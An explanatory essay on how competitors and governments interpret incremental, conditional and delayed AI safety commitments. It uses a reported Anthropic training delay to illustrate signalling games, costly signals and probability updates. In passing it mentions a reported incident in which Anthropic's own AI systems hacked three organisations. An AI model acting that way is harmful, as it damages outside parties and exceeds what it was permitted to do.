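# How rivals interpret incremental and delayed safety commitments by AI developers

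## What AI developers promise and who is watching

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public promises about safety, such as testing a model before release, withholding it if it fails, letting outsiders inspect their work or, more recently, slowing down. Many of these promises are voluntary and can be revised by the company, so competitors and governments have to judge how far to rely on them. A promise is harder to judge when it is made in stages, comes late, or has exceptions or conditions. Economists and international relations scholars study such judgements as part of signalling.

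On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a language model's basic capabilities form. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei said the company needed the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. He said no safety or security incident had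 caused the delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Amodei calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) defines pacing across a whole jurisdiction, as moderating when developers there reach AI above a specified level of capability. By that definition, one company's delay achieves nothing if a competitor reaches the same level on the original date. Much of the value of Anthropic's six-week delay therefore depends on how other companies and governments interpret it.

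### Staged, partial, conditional and late commitments

A staged commitment is one that a developer takes on in steps, each larger or stricter than the last. Anthropic's 14-day wait may be the first step of one. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* contrasted that with Anthropic's much shorter wait. Amodei said the company may lengthen its own wait over time, but until it does, observers cannot tell whether the 14 days are a first step or the whole commitment.

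Both of Anthropic's measures are partial commitments, meaning they cover only some models, activities or rules. The postponement applies to one pretraining run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) relays a note in the essay that research continuing in the meantime will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to work on making later models more capable. During those two weeks, Anthropic can still use models it has cleared for internal use to do safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

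A conditional commitment binds only if a stated condition holds. Anthropic said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, so the company itself judges whether the condition holds. Other schemes tie the condition to an event that outsiders could observe, or to what rivals do. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes such a scheme, in which a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research, other developers are notified and pause related work, and nobody resumes until the models meet safety thresholds. Amodei also writes in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders cannot observe when a company's belief changes.

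A commitment is late if a developer makes or fulfils it after its deadline, after rivals have acted, or after an incident has forced the developer to act. For example, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more capable models, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had still not published everything it had promised about the fourth level. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its current policy did state capability thresholds for the fourth.

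A delayed commitment is different from a commitment to delay, in which a developer undertakes to do something later than it had planned. A developer can make a commitment to delay on time, and the overdue definition of a safety level did not delay any model. The announcement of 30 November was a commitment to delay, but whether it was also late is open to argument. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists half a dozen incidents between July and September 2026, including Anthropic's disclosure that its own systems had hacked three organisations. Whether someone calls the commitment late will depend on whether they think these incidents forced the company to act or accept Amodei's account of a proactive decision.

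### The observers and their questions

Competing developers have the most immediate stake. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor that slows down in response to a sham commitment loses ground it may not recover. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay, describes having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Competitors do have an advantage over other observers because they run the same kind of business. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the interval on later training stages anyway.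 An engineer at a rival laboratory can estimate how long such an interval normally lasts, which most legislators cannot do.

A developer's home government, unlike its competitors, can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, and Amodei asks the US government to do so. He wants mandatory risk assessments, testing, audits and waiting periods, outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. The postponement gives members of Congress some evidence that a developer can operate under such rules. It also gives them a reason to ask whether Anthropic is recommending rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors could.

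Foreign governments, above all China's, see less of what AI developers do. They must also judge a company and its state together, since Anthropic's restraint is of little use to China if the US government encourages other American laboratories to do the work Anthropic holds back from. Amodei's plan of September 2026, which he restates in the new essay, combines coordination with China on safety with "holding the line on export controls", the American limits on what technology China may buy, so a Chinese official can reasonably wonder whether the plan is meant to slow the AI race or to secure the American lead.

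A developer cannot address its rivals alone, because a public statement reaches all of these audiences at once. Investors were reading too, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, which applies signalling theory to AI companies, Rosenstock (2023) argues that a central difficulty is that the same public act can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators.

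Any observer needs to know whether the developer wants restraint, whether it can withstand the consequences of restraint, and whether it will maintain restraint when doing so becomes unpleasant.

In his essay, Amodei says he is convinced that the industry must slow down, but he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His strategy for Anthropic, which he calls the Race to the Top, is to make careful practices attractive enough that other companies copy them. He concedes that this works better if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading speeds the field up. Observers should therefore expect Anthropic to want both restraint and the lead.

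A developer may sincerely want restraint but lack the money, the lead or the patient shareholders to sustain it, in which case its sincerity is little help to anyone who relied on it. Giving up six weeks would use up a large part of a lead of a few months. However, a company whose progress is speeding up can give up more time, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported.

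The best evidence of whether a developer will keep a promise is how it has treated earlier ones. In September Anthropic pledged to admit the outside evaluators described above, and it has since begun working with some. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pledge but judged that the laboratories had stopped short of the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. This is one commentator's assessment, but it shows how a developer can deliver less than it promised even if it made the promise honestly.

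### Two kinds of resolve

Resolve is the willingness to make sacrifices to keep to a stated course. An AI developer can be resolute about safety, giving up time or revenue to meet its own standards. It can also be resolute about competition, accepting expense and danger to avoid falling behind. An observer who doesn't distinguish between the two will misjudge developers, because a single act can raise its estimate of one kind of resolve and lower its estimate of the other.

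Anthropic let a planned starting month go by, and rivals can interpret the six-week delay in several ways. A rival looking for a partner in restraint will see resolve about safety, because Anthropic gave up time for better security. One looking for an opening will see competitive weakness, and may conclude that Anthropic would give up time again under pressure. The announcement also disclosed a shortfall, since Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The delay can even be read as competitive strength, on the view that only a developer that feels comfortably placed can spare the weeks. An observer's interpretation depends on what it already believed and what it thinks Anthropic stood to gain.

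### Signals and beliefs

A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer what the sender wants or will do. Rosenstock stresses that this includes press releases, ethical principles and anything else a company visibly does, leaves undone or leaves unsaid, whether or not it meant to communicate. An observer can therefore find a signal misleading without accusing the sender of deceit.

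Rosenstock starts from a simple model in which one person sees how a coin has landed and sends a message to another, who sees only the message and must guess heads or tails. If both want the guess to be right, any code will work, and with some feedback they will settle on one. But if the sender wants the other to guess heads however the coin lands, the sender will always say "heads", and the receiver will learn nothing. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, meaning a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely, and that usually requires nothing of the sender. Rosenstock concludes that a declaration of good intentions cannot by itself signal good intentions, and that it must reliably go together with good behaviour.

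A simple model of safety promises has two types of developer. A sincere developer will keep a safety commitment even when doing so hurts it, while a pretender wants only the benefits of being trusted. An observer starts with an estimate of the chance that the developer is sincere, called the prior, and revises it after the announcement to form the posterior. How far the posterior differs from the prior depends on how much more likely a sincere developer would be than a pretender to make that announcement.

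Suppose, as an invented example, that a competitor thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Anthropic is sincere, and that 80 in 100 sincere developers in Anthropic's position would postpone a training run, but only 40 in 100 pretenders would. Among 200 developers, half of each type, 80 sincere ones and 40 pretenders would postpone. Two thirds of those 120 are sincere, so the competitor's estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when Anthropic postpones. If pretenders were just as likely to postpone as sincere developers, the estimate would stay at 1/2, because postponing would be no evidence of sincerity.

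### A game between two developers

Whether a move from 1/2 to 2/3 matters depends on what the competitor stands to win and lose. In the example below, two developers each choose whether to pace or to race without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each cell lists the first developer's payoff first.

| | Second developer paces | Second developer races |
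|---|---|---|
| First developer paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First developer races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer does best when both pace and worst when it paces alone. This matches a common complaint, which Rosenstock also takes up, that even a well-meaning company may be unable to bear the cost of better practices by itself. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, ascribed roughly these preferences to Anthropic. He said the company asks everyone, itself included, to slow down, but will not stop alone while others continue. He explained this with his own figures: if you think AI has about an 80% chance of going well when you build it quickly and only about 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

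Let *p* be the first developer's estimate of the probability that the second will pace. Pacing gives the first developer 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4*p*. Racing gives it an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. If *p* is 1/2, the developer expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. The second developer reasons the same way. Two companies that both want restraint can therefore end up racing, and get 2 each instead of 4, because each thinks the other is only 60% likely to pace.

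The hypothetical postponement above raised the competitor's estimate that the developer is sincere from 1/2 to 2/3, exactly to the threshold. But a sincere developer may still race if it doubts its rival. If only nine in ten sincere developers would pace, and no insincere developer would, the probability that the developer paces is 0.6 and the competitor still races. A developer that hopes to change its rival's conduct must therefore show both that it wants restraint and that it expects the rival to respond.

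Promises alone work poorly here, even between developers with these fairly friendly preferences. A developer that has privately decided to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races, so it has every reason to announce that it will pace.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a developer with a secure lead loses less by pacing alone, getting 1 instead of 0, it needs only an even chance that the other will pace. If instead the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 3.5, perhaps because the next model is expected to speed up all later research, the required probability rises to 4/5. At a payoff of 4, it reaches 1.

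If the prize for racing against a rival that paces rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes the better choice whatever a developer believes about its rival. It gives 5 rather than 4 if the rival paces, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Game theorists call this second game the prisoner's dilemma and the first the stag hunt or assurance game. In the assurance game, a developer that proves it will pace gives its rival a reason to pace too, because the rival then gets 4 for pacing and 3 for racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that sees the same proof knows it can get 5 by racing. Signals of restraint therefore help only when mutual restraint is each side's first choice. A rival does best to treat Anthropic's postponement as resolve about safety in the assurance game and as weakness in competition in the prisoner's dilemma.

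An observer therefore wants to know how a developer ranks the outcomes. The blogger thezvi asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party, and presumed that he would not. If that is right, no exchange of signals could bring Anthropic to an indefinite pause, since it would prefer to continue even if everyone else stopped. The answer may well differ for a smaller measure. Amodei asks for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days that would bind Anthropic and its competitors, which suggests that he ranks shared restraint of that size above racing alone, though asking for a law is much easier than obeying one. The result would still depend on how rivals rank the outcomes. If a single rival values racing alone at 5, it races whatever Anthropic does, and Anthropic does better to race as well, since it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

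## How the cost of a commitment shows whether it is sincere

An insincere developer can announce a delay as easily as a sincere one, but it may lose more by going through with it. A costly signal is an act that hurts a sincere sender less than an insincere one. If a month's delay hurt every developer equally, and every developer gained equally from a rival's trust, then either all of them would delay or none would, and the rival would learn nothing by watching, however much the delay hurt. The rival has to compare how much the act hurts a sincere developer with how much it would hurt an insincere one.

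### The costly-signal model

A developer knows whether it is sincere and decides how long to postpone a training run. A rival sees the length of the delay, but not the developer's motives, and decides whether to trust it. That trust is worth *B* to the developer, perhaps because rivals slow down or good engineers apply for jobs. Each week of delay leaves a sincere developer worse off by *c* and a pretender worse off by *k*. The pretender loses more because it cares only about its lead and its revenue, and the delay reduces both. A sincere developer loses them too, but it values the safety work it does during the delay, which makes up for part of the loss.

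A delay of *w* weeks tells the two types apart when

*cw* ≤ *B* < *kw*

The sincere developer then delays, because it loses no more by delaying than trust is worth, while a pretender would lose more than that and doesn't. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. Neither type can do better by copying the other, and the rival is right to trust every developer that delays.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust is worth 10 and that a sincere developer loses 1 for each week of delay while a pretender loses 3. The pretender comes out ahead if the delay is shorter than 10/3 (about 3.3) weeks, and the sincere developer if it is shorter than 10 weeks. A delay between 3.3 and 10 weeks therefore lets a rival tell them apart. The table gives each developer's net gain, the value of trust minus the loss from waiting, if the rival trusts anyone who waits that long. Its last column covers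 a pretender that keeps its researchers busy on smaller experiments during the delay, as Anthropic has done, and so halves its weekly loss to 1.5.

| Length of delay | Sincere developer | Pretender | Pretender that continues research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 weeks | 4 | −8 | 1 |
| 12 weeks | −2 | −26 | −8 |

A six-week delay costs the ordinary pretender 18, far more than trust is worth. A pretender that continues its research bears a cost of only 9, so it will wait too. The rival would have to insist on a delay of more than 6.7 weeks to deter it. Delays of the same length can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on how much work stops.

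A rival updates its odds that a developer is sincere by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an act is from a sincere developer than from a pretender. In the earlier example, 80 in 100 sincere developers and 40 in 100 pretenders postponed a run, so the ratio was 2 and even odds became two to one. When sincere developers and pretenders both always delay, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium, the ratio is 1 and the rival's odds don't change.

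In the table, the rival trusts the developer either fully or not at all. Suppose instead that the value of trust to a developer is 10 times the probability the rival assigns to its being sincere, that this probability starts at 1/2, and that every sincere developer waits six weeks. If every pretender also waited, at a cost of 9, the probability would stay at 1/2 and trust would be worth only 5, so the pretenders would lose by waiting. If no pretender waited, the rival would be certain that any developer who did was sincere, and a pretender would gain by waiting. In equilibrium, one pretender in nine waits, which makes the probability 0.9 and the value of trust 9, equal to the cost of waiting. So a delay may still be good evidence of sincerity even when some pretenders also wait. If six weeks costs a pretender 5 or less, every pretender waits and the delay is no longer evidence.

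Rewards for looking sincere weaken the signal if insincere companies can get them too. Amodei describes one such reward, easier recruitment, in explaining his Race to the Top. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in it. This may well be a good way to spread careful practices, but insincere companies also want good engineers. The more a practice helps with recruitment, the less a rival can conclude about the motives of a company that adopts it. The blogger thezvi worries that some recruits name the practice only because Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, in which case the other companies would overestimate how much the practice helps with recruitment.

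The model also assumes that trust is worth the same to both types, but a pretender may value it far more. If it expects rivals' trust to let it build a decisive lead worth 100, it would wait up to 33 weeks at a cost of 3 a week, while the sincere developer still gives up after 10, so no delay the sincere developer would accept can distinguish it from the pretender. Patell and Guest (2026) find a similar difficulty for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive government might accept almost any cost today if patience brought it overwhelming power later, which they call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's intentions can change after it has sent the signal, either because new people take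 office or because power changes the people already there.

Companies also change leaders and acquire shareholders, and they too may behave differently when they are close to winning. Afterimage, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, didn't expect Amodei to announce a mostly fake pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain. Afterimage made an exception for the last few months before AI greatly surpasses human abilities. If that is right, Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is weak evidence of what it would do in those months, which may be when its rivals most need to know.

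### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make a signal costly. It can sink costs, by spending money or effort it can't recover, or it can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because a leader who has promised to fight finds it harder to back down. Kai Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The four mechanisms differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

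| | Later conduct does not change the bill | Later conduct changes the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays at the start | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Sender pays later | Instalment cost | Tied hands |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four kinds of costly signal to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well, but a sender bears sunk costs and instalment costs even when it keeps its word.

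CSET's examples of sunk costs include large investments in facilities for testing AI. Anthropic has incurred a sunk cost by setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which Mathur lists among the company's other measures in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay itself was partly a sunk cost by the time Amodei announced it, because the planned starting date in November had passed and Anthropic could not get those days back. The remaining weeks until January were still a promise. A sunk cost does not stop a developer from racing afterwards, so it is useful to a rival mostly as evidence of the developer's priorities. It can also change the developer's incentives. Patell and Guest point out that a country that mobilises troops shows resolve and also improves its chances in a war. Similarly, a company that has already built secure clusters will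 find it cheaper to follow strict security rules later.

A developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, if customers, employees or courts would punish it for breaking the commitment. Anthropic's share prospectus may bind the company more tightly than Amodei's essay does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the postponement, notes that the prospectus of 26 October already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in it carries legal risk. Patell and Guest argue that tied hands reassure an adversary only if the penalty for breaking the promise would outweigh anything even an aggressive government could gain, and they doubt that damage to its reputation would be enough if it could gain overwhelming power.

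Instalment costs are ones a developer pays repeatedly over time. CSET suggests ongoing checks on AI systems and accounting for how data centres use their chips as examples. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse are a commercial example. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the filters block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models. Anthropic bears this cost for as long as it keeps the filters, and a competitor can see part of it in its own sales. Instalment costs help with the type shift problem because a rival gets new evidence each time the developer pays, and a warning if the developer stops.

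A reducible cost is one that the developer pays at the start and can recover through its later behaviour. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. A developer that accepts a slower or weaker model to make it interpretable may recover the expense over the years through easier audits and customers who need to understand the model's decisions. A developer that plans to avoid audits is less likely to recover it, so the same investment costs a pretender more, which is the difference between the types that the basic model requires.

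If no cost is large enough to show that a commitment is sincere, a sender can try to remove the option of cheating. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees, meaning actions that make it difficult or impossible for a government to do what its adversaries fear. The versions they consider most effective depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

### Reassuring a rival

Fearon studied how governments show that they would fight. A developer that proposes pacing must instead reassure a rival that it will not exploit the rival's restraint. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models two sides, neither of which knows whether the other would rather cooperate or take advantage. One side can make a concession that leaves it exposed. An untrustworthy side will also make the concession if it is too small, hoping to gain more later, while even a trustworthy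 side will not risk one that is too large. A concession between those limits can persuade a suspicious rival. Kydd used the model to explain how Soviet concessions helped to end the Cold War.

The payoffs from the two games above show why reassurance is hard. Suppose a rival will pace if it trusts the developer and race otherwise. If both race, each gets 2. If the rival trusts a sincere developer, both pace and the developer gets 4. If it trusts a pretender, the pretender gets 5 by racing while the rival paces. Trust is therefore worth 2 to the sincere developer and 3 to the pretender.

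A concession can't distinguish a sincere developer from a pretender if both lose the same amount by making it, because the pretender will accept any loss that the sincere developer will. The sincere developer must lose no more than 2 and the pretender more than 3, which is over one and a half times as much. A developer that wants to reassure its rivals should therefore give up something that would be especially useful for overtaking them. Researchers and computing power used to build the next model are more useful for that than money spent on publicity.

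### Whether observers respond as the theory predicts

These models assume that observers work out what a pretender would have done. Quek tested this assumption in an experiment, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016). Participants who sent signals used sunk costs to convey resolve, much as the theory predicts, but those who received the signals did not give those costs the predicted weight.

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the public and Israeli politicians who had served in the Knesset, the country's parliament. Participants read about an international dispute and judged how determined a foreign leader was. The leader seemed more determined after making a public threat, which makes it harder to back down (tying hands), and after mobilising the military, which spends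 money upfront (sinking costs). The politicians differed in how far they believed these signals, and their general views on foreign policy explained the differences better than their military or political experience did.

The experiments support the idea that costs can persuade people, including people who have held power, but a developer cannot count on it. They also dealt with resolve in conflicts between states. Threats and concessions may work differently, since someone who already fears a rival has more reason to believe its threats than its concessions. CSET adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An engineer at a competing laboratory may see a six-week delay as a serious loss, while an official used to defence projects may see it as an ordinary scheduling change.

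### What Anthropic gave up by holding back models

One of CSET's case studies examines how private companies signalled their intentions when they developed and released language models. In 2022, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude until a competitor had released something similar, which OpenAI did that November with ChatGPT. The case study treats the potential loss of revenue as an instalment cost and the decision as a signal of restraint, since an earlier release might have set off the hurried competition that followed ChatGPT. It also discusses the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described at length the model's risks and the company's attempts to reduce them. The card conveyed some concern for safety by giving critics detailed material to use against OpenAI, but the rush that ChatGPT had set off four months earlier overshadowed it. Helen Toner,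 who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board when the study was published.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude looks more expensive now than it could have in 2022, when nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. The cost Anthropic expected when it made the decision is the one that matters to a rival judging its sincerity. ChatGPT's success shows that Anthropic missed a very large opportunity, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic knowingly gave one up.

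By 2026 Anthropic had a much better idea of what its models could earn. On 21 October Amodei claimed that it had made a larger sacrifice with Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that he was answering Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to a limited group of partners for defensive work until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks and made the models generally available. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. He did not estimate the lost revenue, though he said that releasing the model to everyone would have been much more economically rational.

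Holding Mythos back is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere developer would have released it in February. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision. Three days before announcing the restricted release in April, Anthropic stopped its subscriptions from covering outside tools that run Claude as an agent, and the head of its coding product spoke of having to manage capacity. Its chat service had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, which R&D World takes as another sign of strain. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos to all its customers, it gave up less by holding the model back, and an insincere developer short of chips might have done the same. The evidence for a shortage is circumstantial, and a shortage wouldn't explain why Anthropic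 gave priority to partners working on cyber defence.

The hold also had a commercial benefit. Anthropic published test results showing that a model most people could not use beat its competitors on nearly every benchmark. An insincere developer would have welcomed the attention, so a rival has to subtract the value of that attention from whatever the four months cost Anthropic.

thezvi accepts that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks that other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. If circumstances would have forced a pretender to do the same thing, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a rival learns little, even from an enormous sacrifice. Calvin had a list of his own, which included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and a team designing Anthropic's own chips. Amodei described these as ordinary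 business that predated his call for pacing. They do not cancel the sacrifice over Mythos, but they show that Anthropic was paying heavily to stay in front during the same year, so a competitor should be slow to read the hold as a loss of competitive resolve.

### What the six-week postponement cost

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". He cites the narrow gaps between American companies and their lead over Chinese models, which is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Anthropic lost the full six weeks, it would lose about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and between a ninth and a quarter of its lead over a Chinese one.

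Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller figure from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group's model puts the resulting median delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, or 5% to 7% of six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland stresses that Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Researchers who keep working can start the postponed run in January with better methods than they had in November.

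The same group thinks more of the 14-day rule. If Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months. These figures are midpoints of wide ranges, and they assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. A two-week wait can achieve more than a six-week one because the developer repeats it with each new model, and because it restricts the use of new models to build better ones. But Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and the estimates of two and four weeks hold only if it continues for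 years or until the transition is over.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Amodei's "very substantial" refers to what Anthropic may lose in its race with competitors, while Lifland's two to three days refer to when dangerous capabilities arrive. A rival judging whether Anthropic is sincere needs to know the cost to Anthropic, while a government judging whether the public is safer needs to know the benefit. The two can differ widely. Destroying a billion dollars' worth of office furniture would cost a developer a great deal without making anyone safer, whereas fixing a serious security flaw in an afternoon would cost it almost nothing and might do a great deal of good.

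Lifland's figures also leave out the benefits of the security and alignment work that Anthropic planned for the extra weeks. If work done in those six weeks prevents a foreign intelligence service from stealing the next model, the delay will have been worth far more than two or three days. The delay will have been worth little if the work achieves nothing, however much revenue Anthropic gave up.

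If Lifland's estimate is right and six weeks without pretraining delays the automation of AI research by only a few days, an insincere developer that mainly wants to automate research first would lose very little by waiting. It would probably accept the delay for a modest gain in trust. An insincere developer that cares mainly about next year's sales would lose more, because customers would get the next model later. Anthropic's postponement is therefore better evidence against a sales motive than against a desire to automate research first.

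Outsiders know the original schedule only from Anthropic's own account, and even if that account is accurate, the commercial loss is hard to measure. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the products it was selling that quarter arrived on time. This shows only that customers had not yet been affected, since a training run that starts in January would not have produced anything to sell in November. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

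Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press. If the essay caused the rise, the postponement brought Anthropic an immediate reward that an insincere company would have welcomed just as much. Tech Trenches concedes that the essay's effect cannot be isolated, because index funds had to buy the stock that day when MSCI added it to its global indexes. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, so the price may already have reflected it.

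What Anthropic gave up by waiting also depends on what its competitors were doing. RogerDearnaley, whose comment on StanislavKrym's post is the source of the odds quoted earlier, thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less than six weeks to its closest competitor, and could have expected to lose less when it chose to wait.

He also argued that the delay was only one of several costly steps. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train its models and run them for users, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. An insincere company would want to do much of the security work too, since any company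 wants to protect its models and trade secrets from theft. Moving senior people away from building the next model is better evidence of sincerity, because competitors badly want such people for that work and a company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to spare them.

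## Commitments made in small steps

A developer can win trust gradually by making a small commitment, keeping it, and then offering a larger one, as Anthropic may be doing with its 14-day wait. A small step risks little, because a rival that exploits it gains little. But it is also weak evidence of sincerity, because a pretender may find it worthwhile too. In the earlier example, a two-week delay reduced a pretender's payoff by 6, but the pretender still gained 4 overall if the delay won its rival's trust. A staged commitment therefore works only if many pieces of weak evidence add up to strong evidence before the stakes get high.

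### The case for starting small

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer will pace only if it believes the probability that its rival will pace is at least 2/3, so a developer that puts this probability at 0.3 will race.

Suppose the two first play a trial round for a tenth of the stakes, and each will pace in the full game only if both paced in the trial. If the developer paces in the trial and its rival races, the developer gets 0.2 less than if it had raced too. If both pace, the developer can expect 4 in the full game instead of 2. If the probability that the rival paces in the trial is 0.3, the developer averages 2.72 over the two rounds by pacing in the trial and 2.23 by racing, so pacing is worth the risk. If the trial were as large as the full game, the developer would average 3.8 by pacing in the trial and 4.3 by racing, so it would race.

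Joel Watson studied a more general version in *Starting Small and Commitment*. Two partners, neither of whom knows whether the other is trustworthy, jointly set the stakes of their relationship and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start low and grow, and it quickly becomes clear who is trustworthy. Trustworthy partners can end up cooperating no matter how pessimistic they were at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) adds a strong condition on how partners may renegotiate as they learn about each other. Only starting small meets that condition, but it takes longer to become clear who is trustworthy. A developer that can rewrite its promises at any time is probably closer to this second case.

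### How many steps a rival needs to see

The trial round works well because it exposes insincere developers immediately. Rivals learn less from most steps, since insincere developers keep some promises and sincere ones break some.

Suppose a rival's prior is 0.3, and it will pace once it is 2/3 sure that the developer is sincere. In odds, it has to get from 3:7 to 2:1, so the evidence must multiply its odds by 14/3, or about 4.7. If a sincere developer keeps each step with probability 0.95 and a pretender with probability 0.8, each kept step has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. After *n* kept steps the odds are

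(3/7) × (0.95/0.8)ⁿ

and they pass 2:1 at the ninth step. If the steps are hard enough that a pretender keeps each one with probability only 0.4, the ratio is about 2.4 and two steps are enough.

| Steps kept | Probability of sincerity, easy steps | Probability of sincerity, hard steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.67 | over 0.99 |

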